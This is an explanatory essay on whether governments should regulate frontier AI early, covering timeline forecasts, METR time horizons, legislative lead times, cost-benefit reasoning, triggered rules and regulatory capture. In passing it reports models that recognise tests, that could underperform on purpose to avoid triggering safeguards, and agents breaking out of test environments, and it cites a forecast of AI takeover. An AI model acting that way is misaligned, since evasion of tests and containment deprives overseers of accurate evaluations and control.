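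These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They therefore can't show that regulation wouldn't change the date.

Others read the same evidence more cautiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought many people were reacting to things they should have noticed months earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that AI Futures researchers pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. A legislature that followed these forecasts closely would have felt less urgency and then more within two years.

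### How long a task can AI complete?

Many arguments about timelines use METR's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long skilled professionals need for each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, mostly by paying people to attempt them. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled professionals two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

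An eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do a day of someone's job either. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be, and gives both groups clear instructions and tasks whose results a computer can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks.

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates are nearer four months. When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its expert panel on April 20, 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80 percent reliability was about 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a model at 3.1 hours, already close to the panel's year-end forecast.

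The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for reaching eight hours at that reliability, while superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon kept doubling from its May value, even at the slower rate of once every seven months, it would pass eight hours by early 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implies a marked slowdown. That may happen, but within weeks the horizon had nearly reached the level they forecast for the end of 2026, which is a reason to trust the experts less on this measure.

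The trend also has problems. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks, and it now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. This made going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time doesn't have to mean a constant rate of improvement.

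In November METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

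Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers quickly. It takes longer to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. If AI research depends mostly on work that a computer can check, it could be automated soon, but if it depends mostly on choosing good directions, the AI Futures dates are probably too early. In August the AI Futures forecasters cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", but the tasks used to test this also had verifiable answers.

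The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is already visible. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he found that it completes much shorter tasks in real research than one would expect from METR's chart. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is good evidence about those two companies, but Naam used little if any data from Anthropic because it hadn't released comparable figures. The AI Futures update relies mainly on Anthropic, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies.

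### The case for longer timelines

Some prominent AI researchers expect advanced AI to take longer because they think current models lack important abilities. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that human-level AI will need a different kind of system. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One reason he gave was that AI agents couldn't keep learning on the job as a new employee does.

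Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. For short timelines, it quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected systems comparable to a country full of highly intelligent people possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who call their position "AI as Normal Technology", make a different argument. They think that even a very capable AI will change the economy slowly, as other general-purpose technologies did, because companies need time to build products around a new capability, reorganize their work and deal with existing regulation. They restate the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*.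 They could be right about the economy even if LeCun is wrong about language models.

Even these positions would once have sounded bold. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. Those with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would arrive within about 30 years and wanted to focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Erdil's 20 years would have put him in the first camp. In the article's subtitle on her site, *Rising Tide*, Toner wrote that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring".

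A commenter on the post replied that timelines had shortened mainly among people the author knew in technology circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also supports the objection, since its median of 2050 is later than Erdil's. But Toner's point still holds against anyone who takes "long timelines" to mean that there is nothing to prepare for, because an expert who expects AGI in 2050 and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2039 is not describing a problem as remote as overpopulation on Mars.

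### What a distant median leaves open

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. To illustrate how much probability a median can leave for the next few years, suppose that AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. No forecaster quoted here holds exactly this view. The chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. If the median is *m* years away, then (1 − *p*)^*m* = 1/2, so the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

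If the median forecast for advanced AI is 2050, 24 years away, the yearly chance of arrival is about 2.8 percent and the chance within three years is about 8 percent. If the median is four years away, those chances rise to about 16 percent and 41 percent. Someone with the shorter forecast has about five times as much reason to worry about the next three years, but someone with the longer one still can't treat the risk as zero.

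The illustration probably overstates the near-term chance that the panel's experts would give. If the yearly chance were constant and the median were 2050, the cumulative chance would reach 25 percent by 2036. The experts gave 2039 as their 25 percent date, so they think the yearly chance is lower now and will rise later. Their 80 percent condition would also reduce the 8 percent to less than 7 percent.

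Even with a median forecast of four years, there is an 18 percent chance that AGI won't have arrived after ten years. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project found his group's model overconfident and lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90 percent to 80 percent. Someone who supports a law because they expect AI to transform everything by 2028 should therefore ask whether the law would still be sensible in 2036.

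### Warning time and lead time

Waiting for evidence is safe only if the warning comes early enough for a government to act before AGI arrives, whatever year that is. If a government needs two years to act, six months' warning would be too little even if it came in 2045, while five years' warning starting tomorrow would be enough.

Timelines affect the case for waiting indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time between warning and harm. Suppose tests reveal a danger some number of capability doublings before models can cause serious harm. The warning time is that number multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings of warning a legislature needs is therefore the time it needs to act divided by the doubling time.

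Actual lead times vary a lot. California was quickest, with SB 53 taking effect a year after Wiener introduced it in January 2025. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but the European Parliament did not add duties for developers of general-purpose models until June 2023. The Act as passed lets the Commission fine these developers from August 2026.

| Rule | Proposed | Enforceable from | Lead time | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
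|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| EU general-purpose rules, from Parliament's version | June 2023 | August 2026 | 38 months | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| EU AI Act, from the first proposal | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 15.8 | 9.0 |

The figure for SB 53 understates how long California took, because the legislature had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. Counting from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months, about the same as New York.

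Suppose, arbitrarily, that a model could cause serious harm once it reached a time horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, a legislature that moved as fast as California did on SB 53 would have to start when models could do two-hour tasks, and one that took as long as New York did would have to start at about 20 minutes. If it doubled every seven months, the starting points would be about five hours at California's pace and just under two hours at New York's. Few legislators would see a model that can do 20 minutes of a programmer's work as the first sign of a catastrophe, and Fithian's results suggest that horizons in that range are a poor guide to difficulty.

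Waiting could still work despite these figures. Tests designed for a particular danger might detect it much earlier than a general measure of coding ability would, and frightened legislators may move faster than they did for these laws. Governments can also shorten the lead time by preparing in advance. A state that already has a law, an office and people who understand the subject can change a rule faster than one starting from nothing, as New York's quick amendment of the RAISE Act suggests.

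### Dangers that don't need human-level AI

Much of the argument about AGI is irrelevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could be very good at finding flaws in software and still be unable to manage a shop. Kapoor and Narayanan's reasons for expecting slow economic change don't apply to these attacks either, as they acknowledge. Someone using AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to retrain staff or check legal duties first, as the hospital would before using AI itself.

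Part of the warning society gets would come from what Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between a new AI capability's first appearance and the point when almost anyone can have it. The first model with the capability is usually expensive and under its developer's control, but the cost of reproducing the capability then falls quickly. In the meantime, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by protecting power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

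Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is "at most a few months". If they are right, the buffer is shorter than every lead time in the table. It also doesn't protect against a criminal who gets a frontier model to cooperate, or against a model that its own developer fails to control. Toner said she was much less confident in adaptation as an answer to a developer losing control of its model.

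Her own example shows how hard it is to tell when a buffer has begun. In April 2025 she thought society had already entered the buffer for models that could help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Since the later biology trial found no significant effect, she may have judged this too early, or the buffer may be longer than people feared.

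Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restricting models gains only a few months, it is better to make society more resilient, because better-defended hospitals and schools are safer from every attacker. They also worry that restrictions would require governments to keep extending their control over who may publish and use AI. But their programme requires legislation, public money and cooperation between agencies, which they admit the federal government is bad at, so it would also take time, probably a lot. They say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency requirements and audits, so someone can accept "AI as Normal Technology" in full and still want laws requiring them now.

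### If the wait is very long or very short

People with long timelines usually say that governments can use the time to learn. Governments can also use it to build institutions. An agency has to hire people who understand the technology, test its methods and earn some trust, which it can do better before an emergency. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his central estimate of the deadline for solving the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, but he can't rule out a deadline within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against early arrival and also to start on treaties and institutions that may take many years. A person who expects AGI in 2050 should find it easy to accept the advice about treaties and institutions.

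Very short timelines create the opposite problem, because a law may take effect too late. According to Zvi's account of the November debate, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. A bill introduced in January 2027 would become enforceable in January 2028 at the speed of SB 53, and in November 2028 at the speed of the RAISE Act. If Christiano is right, a law on either schedule wouldn't help much, and governments would have to rely on laws already in force, emergency powers or an agreement among the developers. That is a reason to have passed laws earlier, which legislators in December 2026 can no longer do.

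A late law could still be worth having, though. Ord compares a newly created superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who isn't yet ready for a senior job, and thinks it could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become ready, depending on the job. If he is right, important decisions about where to use such a system would remain open after its developer had built it. And if the 2027 forecasts are wrong, as the AI Futures forecasters admit is possible, a bill introduced in January would be in force before the date Kokotajlo had been forecasting a few months earlier.

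## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Legislators have to decide how much evidence of a danger to require before they start writing a law, and they can't work that out just from knowing how long a law takes. They may end up with rules for a danger that never appears if they require very little evidence, but the danger may arrive before the rules if they require a lot.

### The evidence dilemma

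The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments started this series of reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain to get a shared account of the science. The 2025 edition warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

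A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) saw greater risks in early action. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warned that premature measures could be harmful as well as ineffective, and that governments might entrench measures that don't work. They recommended neither acting early nor waiting for more evidence.

Their report also shows how quickly evidence on AI goes out of date. It came out in February 2026, drew on work published before December 2025, and found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's horizon at 80 percent reliability had reached 3.1 hours, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Bengio and colleagues also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control. In August, the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), held an event on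 failures to contain AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced such failures in the preceding weeks. The failures don't refute the February judgment, because breaking out of a test environment is far from escaping everyone's control, but a legislator who relied on the report alone would not have known about them.

Some of the evidence also won't emerge if governments simply wait. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Outsiders can't repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. So a government that demands proof of danger before it acts is often demanding it from people who don't have the data, while the companies that have it would bear the cost of any rule.

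The tests have become less reliable in some ways. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release. They also describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

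David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, concluded from problems of this kind that governments should step in even earlier. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, he proposed that they decide which systems are too risky to develop at all and require safety guarantees before development begins. He is right that a test before release comes too late if someone steals the model first. But weak tests are a problem for his proposal too, because if developers can't show that a finished model is safe, it is hard to see how they could guarantee the safety of one they haven't built.

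### Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and option value

Janků's proposal is close to the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids people to do anything that might endanger the public until they have proved it safe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this version bad policy because it ignores the harm regulation can do. Every major technology carries some risk, so the strict principle would have blocked most of them. The EU endorses a milder version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against those of failing to regulate. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes this version.

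Some scholars defend the precautionary principle only for catastrophic harms. They argue that if a loss such as human extinction is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI might be just as large, since a powerful system could help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The same reasoning also counts against any regulation that has a tiny chance of causing extinction, so legislators facing that risk on both sides cannot use the principle to decide whether to regulate.

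Cost-benefit analysis avoids this by using finite numbers. It multiplies the size of a harm by its probability and by the share a rule would prevent, then compares the result with the cost of the rule. Nobody knows these numbers for frontier AI, but writing down estimates at least shows which ones people disagree about.

A simple calculation of this kind leaves out what people might learn later. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Someone who rents in a new city before buying a house pays for this value. In regulation, people tend to use it as an argument for waiting, because a legislature can still pass a law next year but may find it very hard to repeal one passed this year. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress's attempt to regulate home taping in advance, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.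 They also argue that strict rules on nuclear power kept dirtier plants in business, which probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

But waiting can close off choices too. If a developer publishes a model's weights and the model later turns out to be dangerous, neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies. Option value can therefore favor either waiting or acting early, depending on whether the likely harm or the likely bad rule would be harder to undo. By that test, a licensing agency needs a stronger case than a duty to file reports, because it would be harder to undo.

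Laws that block regulation can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, it probably would not have repealed the moratorium, or passed a substantial federal law any time soon. People who want to wait because early rules are hard to reverse should therefore also be wary of preempting state laws early.

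### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) use a mathematical model to work out how fast a society should adopt a promising technology that may prove disastrous. Their model economy has many sectors, all using an old technology, and each can switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will cause a disaster, which arrives at a constant average rate, *λ*. The disaster does damage in every sector that has switched, and with probability *η* a sector can't switch back. The damage is greater the better the technology has become, because people misuse the same capabilities that make it productive.

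Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of *μ*, the probability that one is coming. After *t* years without a disaster, the odds that one is coming are multiplied by e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, *μ* falls to about 8 percent.

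Let *O* and *N* be what a sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, and let the yearly damage after a disaster be *δ* times *N*. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the two technologies improve at yearly rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ. In the simple case that the authors use for their example, a sector should switch once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is what a trapped sector loses from then on, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus any damage beyond the new technology's output. As the new technology improves and *μ* falls, sectors meet the condition one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

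Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

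The paper gives two reasons why a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth also makes the eventual damage grow faster, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 4 percent, a yearly loss that starts at $1 has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent, and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The slower spread doesn't apply to every sector. With the example's numbers, the condition above implies that the faster technology's first sector should switch after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower technology, but that its most dangerous sectors should wait much longer. If the damage from a disaster is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

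Private companies switch too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, might be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore would fix both problems, but a regulator would need to know a great deal to set it. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Another option is a ban in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, with companies in other sectors free to choose when to switch. In the model, some ban of this kind provably improves on having no regulation. This result gives some support to Newsom's view that the law should take into account where people use a system.

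However, the model supports a much weaker conclusion than "slow down AI". It covers how quickly sectors adopt a technology, not how quickly laboratories develop it. It assumes that damage stays within the sectors that have adopted it, so it doesn't describe an agent that escapes from its developer's computers into someone else's. It also includes only one society, with no rival abroad. The starting probability of 20 percent is a guess, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

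The model's most important assumption is that society learns at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has, which makes waiting very attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification but think it reasonable, because people can often recognize possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They also say that early adoption might teach society how to use a technology safely, or might increase the risk. If people learn mostly by using AI, a government that holds it back will still know little about it when it finally allows it. In that case, it makes more sense to try the technology in a few places where mistakes would do little harm.

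The economist Joshua Gans (2024) drew a different lesson from irreversibility, arguing in a newspaper commentary that society should look for ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, if only a tenth of sectors were unable to switch back, instead of half, full adoption of the slower technology should take about 22 years rather than 43. A hospital that keeps its old procedures in working order, for instance, can take the risk of trying AI sooner.

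### An example with numbers

A much simpler calculation can help in assessing a particular bill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that AI causes serious harm before a reactive law could apply, that the harm would cost $100 billion, and that a rule passed now would prevent 20 percent of it. The rule's expected benefit is 0.05 × $100 billion × 0.20, or $1 billion.

A disclosure rule that costs $0.2 billion would then produce a net gain of $0.8 billion. A licensing rule that costs $5 billion and prevents the same share of the harm would lose $4 billion. The table shows how these results change with the probability of harm.

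| Chance of harm before a reactive law | Expected benefit | Net result, disclosure ($0.2 billion) | Net result, licensing ($5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$4.9 billion |
| 1% | $0.2 billion | 0 | −$4.8 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | +$0.8 billion | −$4 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | +$1.8 billion | −$3 billion |
| 25% | $5 billion | +$4.8 billion | 0 |
| 50% | $10 billion | +$9.8 billion | +$5 billion |

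Disclosure breaks even when the probability of harm before a reactive law could apply is 1 percent, and licensing when it is 25 percent. On these figures, two legislators who put that probability at 2 percent and 20 percent should both vote for disclosure and against licensing, though their estimates differ tenfold. Someone who expects superhuman AI next year will use a higher probability than someone who expects it in 2050, but neither should count even a severe harm if Congress could see it coming ten years ahead.

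Licensing may prevent more of the damage than disclosure does. If a licence prevented 60 percent of the damage, it would break even at a probability of about 8 percent. At 5 percent, even a licence that prevented all of the damage would only break even. A legislature that could require disclosure instead should also compare the added benefit of licensing with its added cost. Replacing disclosure with a 60 percent licence would prevent another 40 percent of the damage for another $4.8 billion, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 12 percent.

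The size of the harm matters just as much. If the damage were $1 trillion, the licence that prevents 20 percent of it would break even at a probability of 2.5 percent. If the damage were $500 million, the sum SB 1047 used to define critical harm, preventing a fifth of it in a single incident would save only $100 million, which is too little to justify even the disclosure rule, however likely the incident.

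The 20 percent is the weakest number here, particularly for disclosure, because a company can publish a safety plan without changing anything it does. Still, at a 5 percent chance of harm, the disclosure rule needs to prevent only 4 percent of the damage to cover its cost. That cost includes products that are never developed because of the rule, as well as paperwork. Gans (2024), a research paper on AI adoption, cites a 35 percent fall in patenting for medical implants, where the fear of liability held back innovation.

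### Can early rules increase the danger?

The table is based on the assumption that regulation reduces the danger. Some people who think AI might wipe out humanity oppose most regulation because they expect it to make the outcome worse.

They see several ways this could happen. A law can misdirect effort, because a company that must test for one danger in a set way has fewer people to look for others. Rules can concentrate development in a few large companies or a government project, and whoever controls the most capable systems might then use them to hold on to power. A government might also be worse than a company at making AI behave as people intend. Finally, strict rules in democracies might move development to less careful countries. Winter and Bullock make this last point too, and doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-run risk.

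Delay can also lead to deaths. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of the world's population died each year. If advanced AI would end ageing and disease, then for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This assumes a lot about what AI can do for medicine, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

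Supporters of regulation usually acknowledge that it often goes wrong but reply that doing nothing is more dangerous, just as a patient who will otherwise die can reasonably agree to a risky operation. The strength of this argument depends on how likely catastrophe is without regulation. Suppose that a drastic programme of control would leave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, through dictatorship or incompetence. Someone who puts the risk without the programme at 80 percent should accept it, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should oppose it, although both take the danger seriously. Sceptics add that people who think catastrophe is almost certain may be wrong, in which case a desperate measure would ruin a future that was going well.

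A rule that could either reduce or increase the damage is worth less than it appears. If a licensing law had a 60 percent chance of halving the damage and a 40 percent chance of raising it by half, the expected reduction would be only 10 percent. But these objections are mostly about heavy rules. It is hard to believe that a company would leave the country to avoid reporting its accidents, or that such reports would help anyone become a dictator. Some supporters of a complete pause accept this distinction and would settle, as a minimum, for requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, which would make a secret project much harder to run.

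### Rules that produce evidence

A disclosure rule may therefore reduce the danger a little, and it can give the government some of the evidence it is waiting for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, calls for more transparency from frontier developers and for reporting systems that generate evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have all called for such measures since January 2025 and begun to put them in place, including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The measures are too new to know how useful they will be.

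Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which require a company to publish information, from reporting rules, which require it to send the information to a government agency. Academics and rival companies can check what a developer publishes, but the developer will leave out trade secrets and anything a criminal could use. An agency can ask for the sensitive parts if it can keep them safe and has staff who understand them. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

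Whistleblowers can supply information that neither kind of document contains, but the law protects only some of them. SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only if they come from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address it. General California law protects people who report a violation of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. Winter and Bullock mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. If a developer had released a similar model to everyone without warning, it might have done great damage but probably would not have broken any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would cover such cases by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public.

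Legislators can also call for more evidence to put off a decision. A reporting law avoids this only if someone reads the reports and knows which findings would justify doing more.

### Rules with a trigger

If-then commitments specify in advance what evidence would require action. Winter and Bullock define them as rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to a model if tests show that it can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Supporters and critics of regulation might agree on such a rule even if they disagree about the danger, since a critic who thinks the trigger will never occur should expect the rule to impose little burden.

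So far, AI companies have made most of these promises. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the capabilities that trigger action and the steps that follow. Outsiders have no established way to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A trigger also has to specify what happens if the evidence is unclear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models might help novices to make biological weapons. Lack of proof of safety is a much more cautious trigger than proof of danger, which the same test results would not have met. Two companies can therefore both have an if-then commitment on biological weapons and behave quite differently. A model that underperforms when it detects a test could also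 keep a trigger that requires proof of danger from ever going off.

The earlier example shows roughly what a trigger is worth. Suppose the $0.2 billion disclosure rule prevents no harm by itself, but if there is a real danger, the government has a 50 percent chance of learning about it from the reports in time. The government then imposes the $5 billion licence, which prevents 60 percent of the damage. Suppose also that if there is no danger, there is a 10 percent chance that a false alarm leads the government to impose the licence anyway. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $60 billion, or $1.5 billion. The reports cost $0.2 billion, the useful licences about $0.1 billion on average and the false alarms about $0.5 billion, leaving an expected gain of roughly $0.7 billion. Imposing the licence immediately would have produced an expected loss of $2 billion.

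The triggered rule is worthwhile only if the government gets its warning in time in at least about one case in four. A trigger is therefore a good way to avoid unnecessary regulation, but it does little against a danger that gives no warning, which is what most worries supporters of early rules.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would go much further in preparing to regulate, but hold off on most regulation. Their idea of "radical optionality" is that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term and quickly build the ability to regulate well if they have to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the idea in his newsletter as a third way between regulating and not regulating (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*).

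They start from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. They think nobody knows what AI that powerful would do, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build. Besides reporting rules and whistleblower protection, they want outside audits, better-funded government testing and security standards that make it harder to steal a model's weights. They also want governments to hire more experts than they currently need, and suggest a reserve of industry specialists whom the United States could call on in an emergency.

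The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. They argue that even if there were a 95 percent chance that the money for a measure was wasted, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify the cost many times over. On its own, this argument is too broad, because it would justify nearly any programme that someone could connect with AI, even two that contradict each other. It is stronger for the measures they list, since hiring testers, for example, is unlikely to do much harm if the danger never comes.

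One objection is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their proposed measures only help a government gather information, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Because they take the threat of abuse seriously, they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which, in their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation.

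A government that followed this plan would have good information and capable staff, but if it found an imminent danger, it might still have to wait for a new law from Congress, which enacts very few. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would address this by giving the Secretary of Commerce the kind of power that Winter and Bullock are reluctant to grant. Anyone who prefers to wait therefore has to decide how much power to give the government in advance, and the limits on that power are easier to write before an emergency than during one.

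## How could safety rules come to serve incumbents?

Giving a government power over AI developers gives the developers a reason to influence how officials use that power. For much of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrected market failures (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, 2022). In 1971, the economist George Stigler gave a much less flattering account of regulation.

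### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, started from the state's power to help or hurt any industry by forbidding, compelling, taxing and subsidizing. He accepted that governments sometimes force regulation on an unwilling industry, but his central thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with him, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in the article.

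The theory depends on how a rule's costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and gives five companies $40 million each. Few customers would spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2, but each company would pay for a team of lobbyists. The five companies can also agree on what to ask for far more easily than 100 million customers can.

Stigler expected any industry or occupation with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. His example was trucking, where a company needed a federal certificate to carry goods between states. He noted that more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in each year, yet the number of certified carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

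Stigler's theory of regulation covers occupations as well as industries, so the incumbents that benefit from AI rules need not be AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI that can automate much of human knowledge work will directly challenge the status quo. By Stigler's logic, lawyers or accountants might then support strict AI rules to protect their fees.

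The theory is weaker on how regulation begins. The economist Sam Peltzman, writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, notes that companies have often fought new regulation, including Progressive Era consumer laws, New Deal labor laws and the many social regulations of the 1970s. But once a regulator exists, the industry usually plays a prominent part in its work. Coglianese, in ProMarket, likewise puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. If Peltzman is right, a developer's opposition to a bill is a poor predictor of whom the resulting agency will serve ten years later.

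### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle came to a related theory through a job in government. In 1976 he began reviewing proposed federal regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he instead met industry representatives who didn't always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

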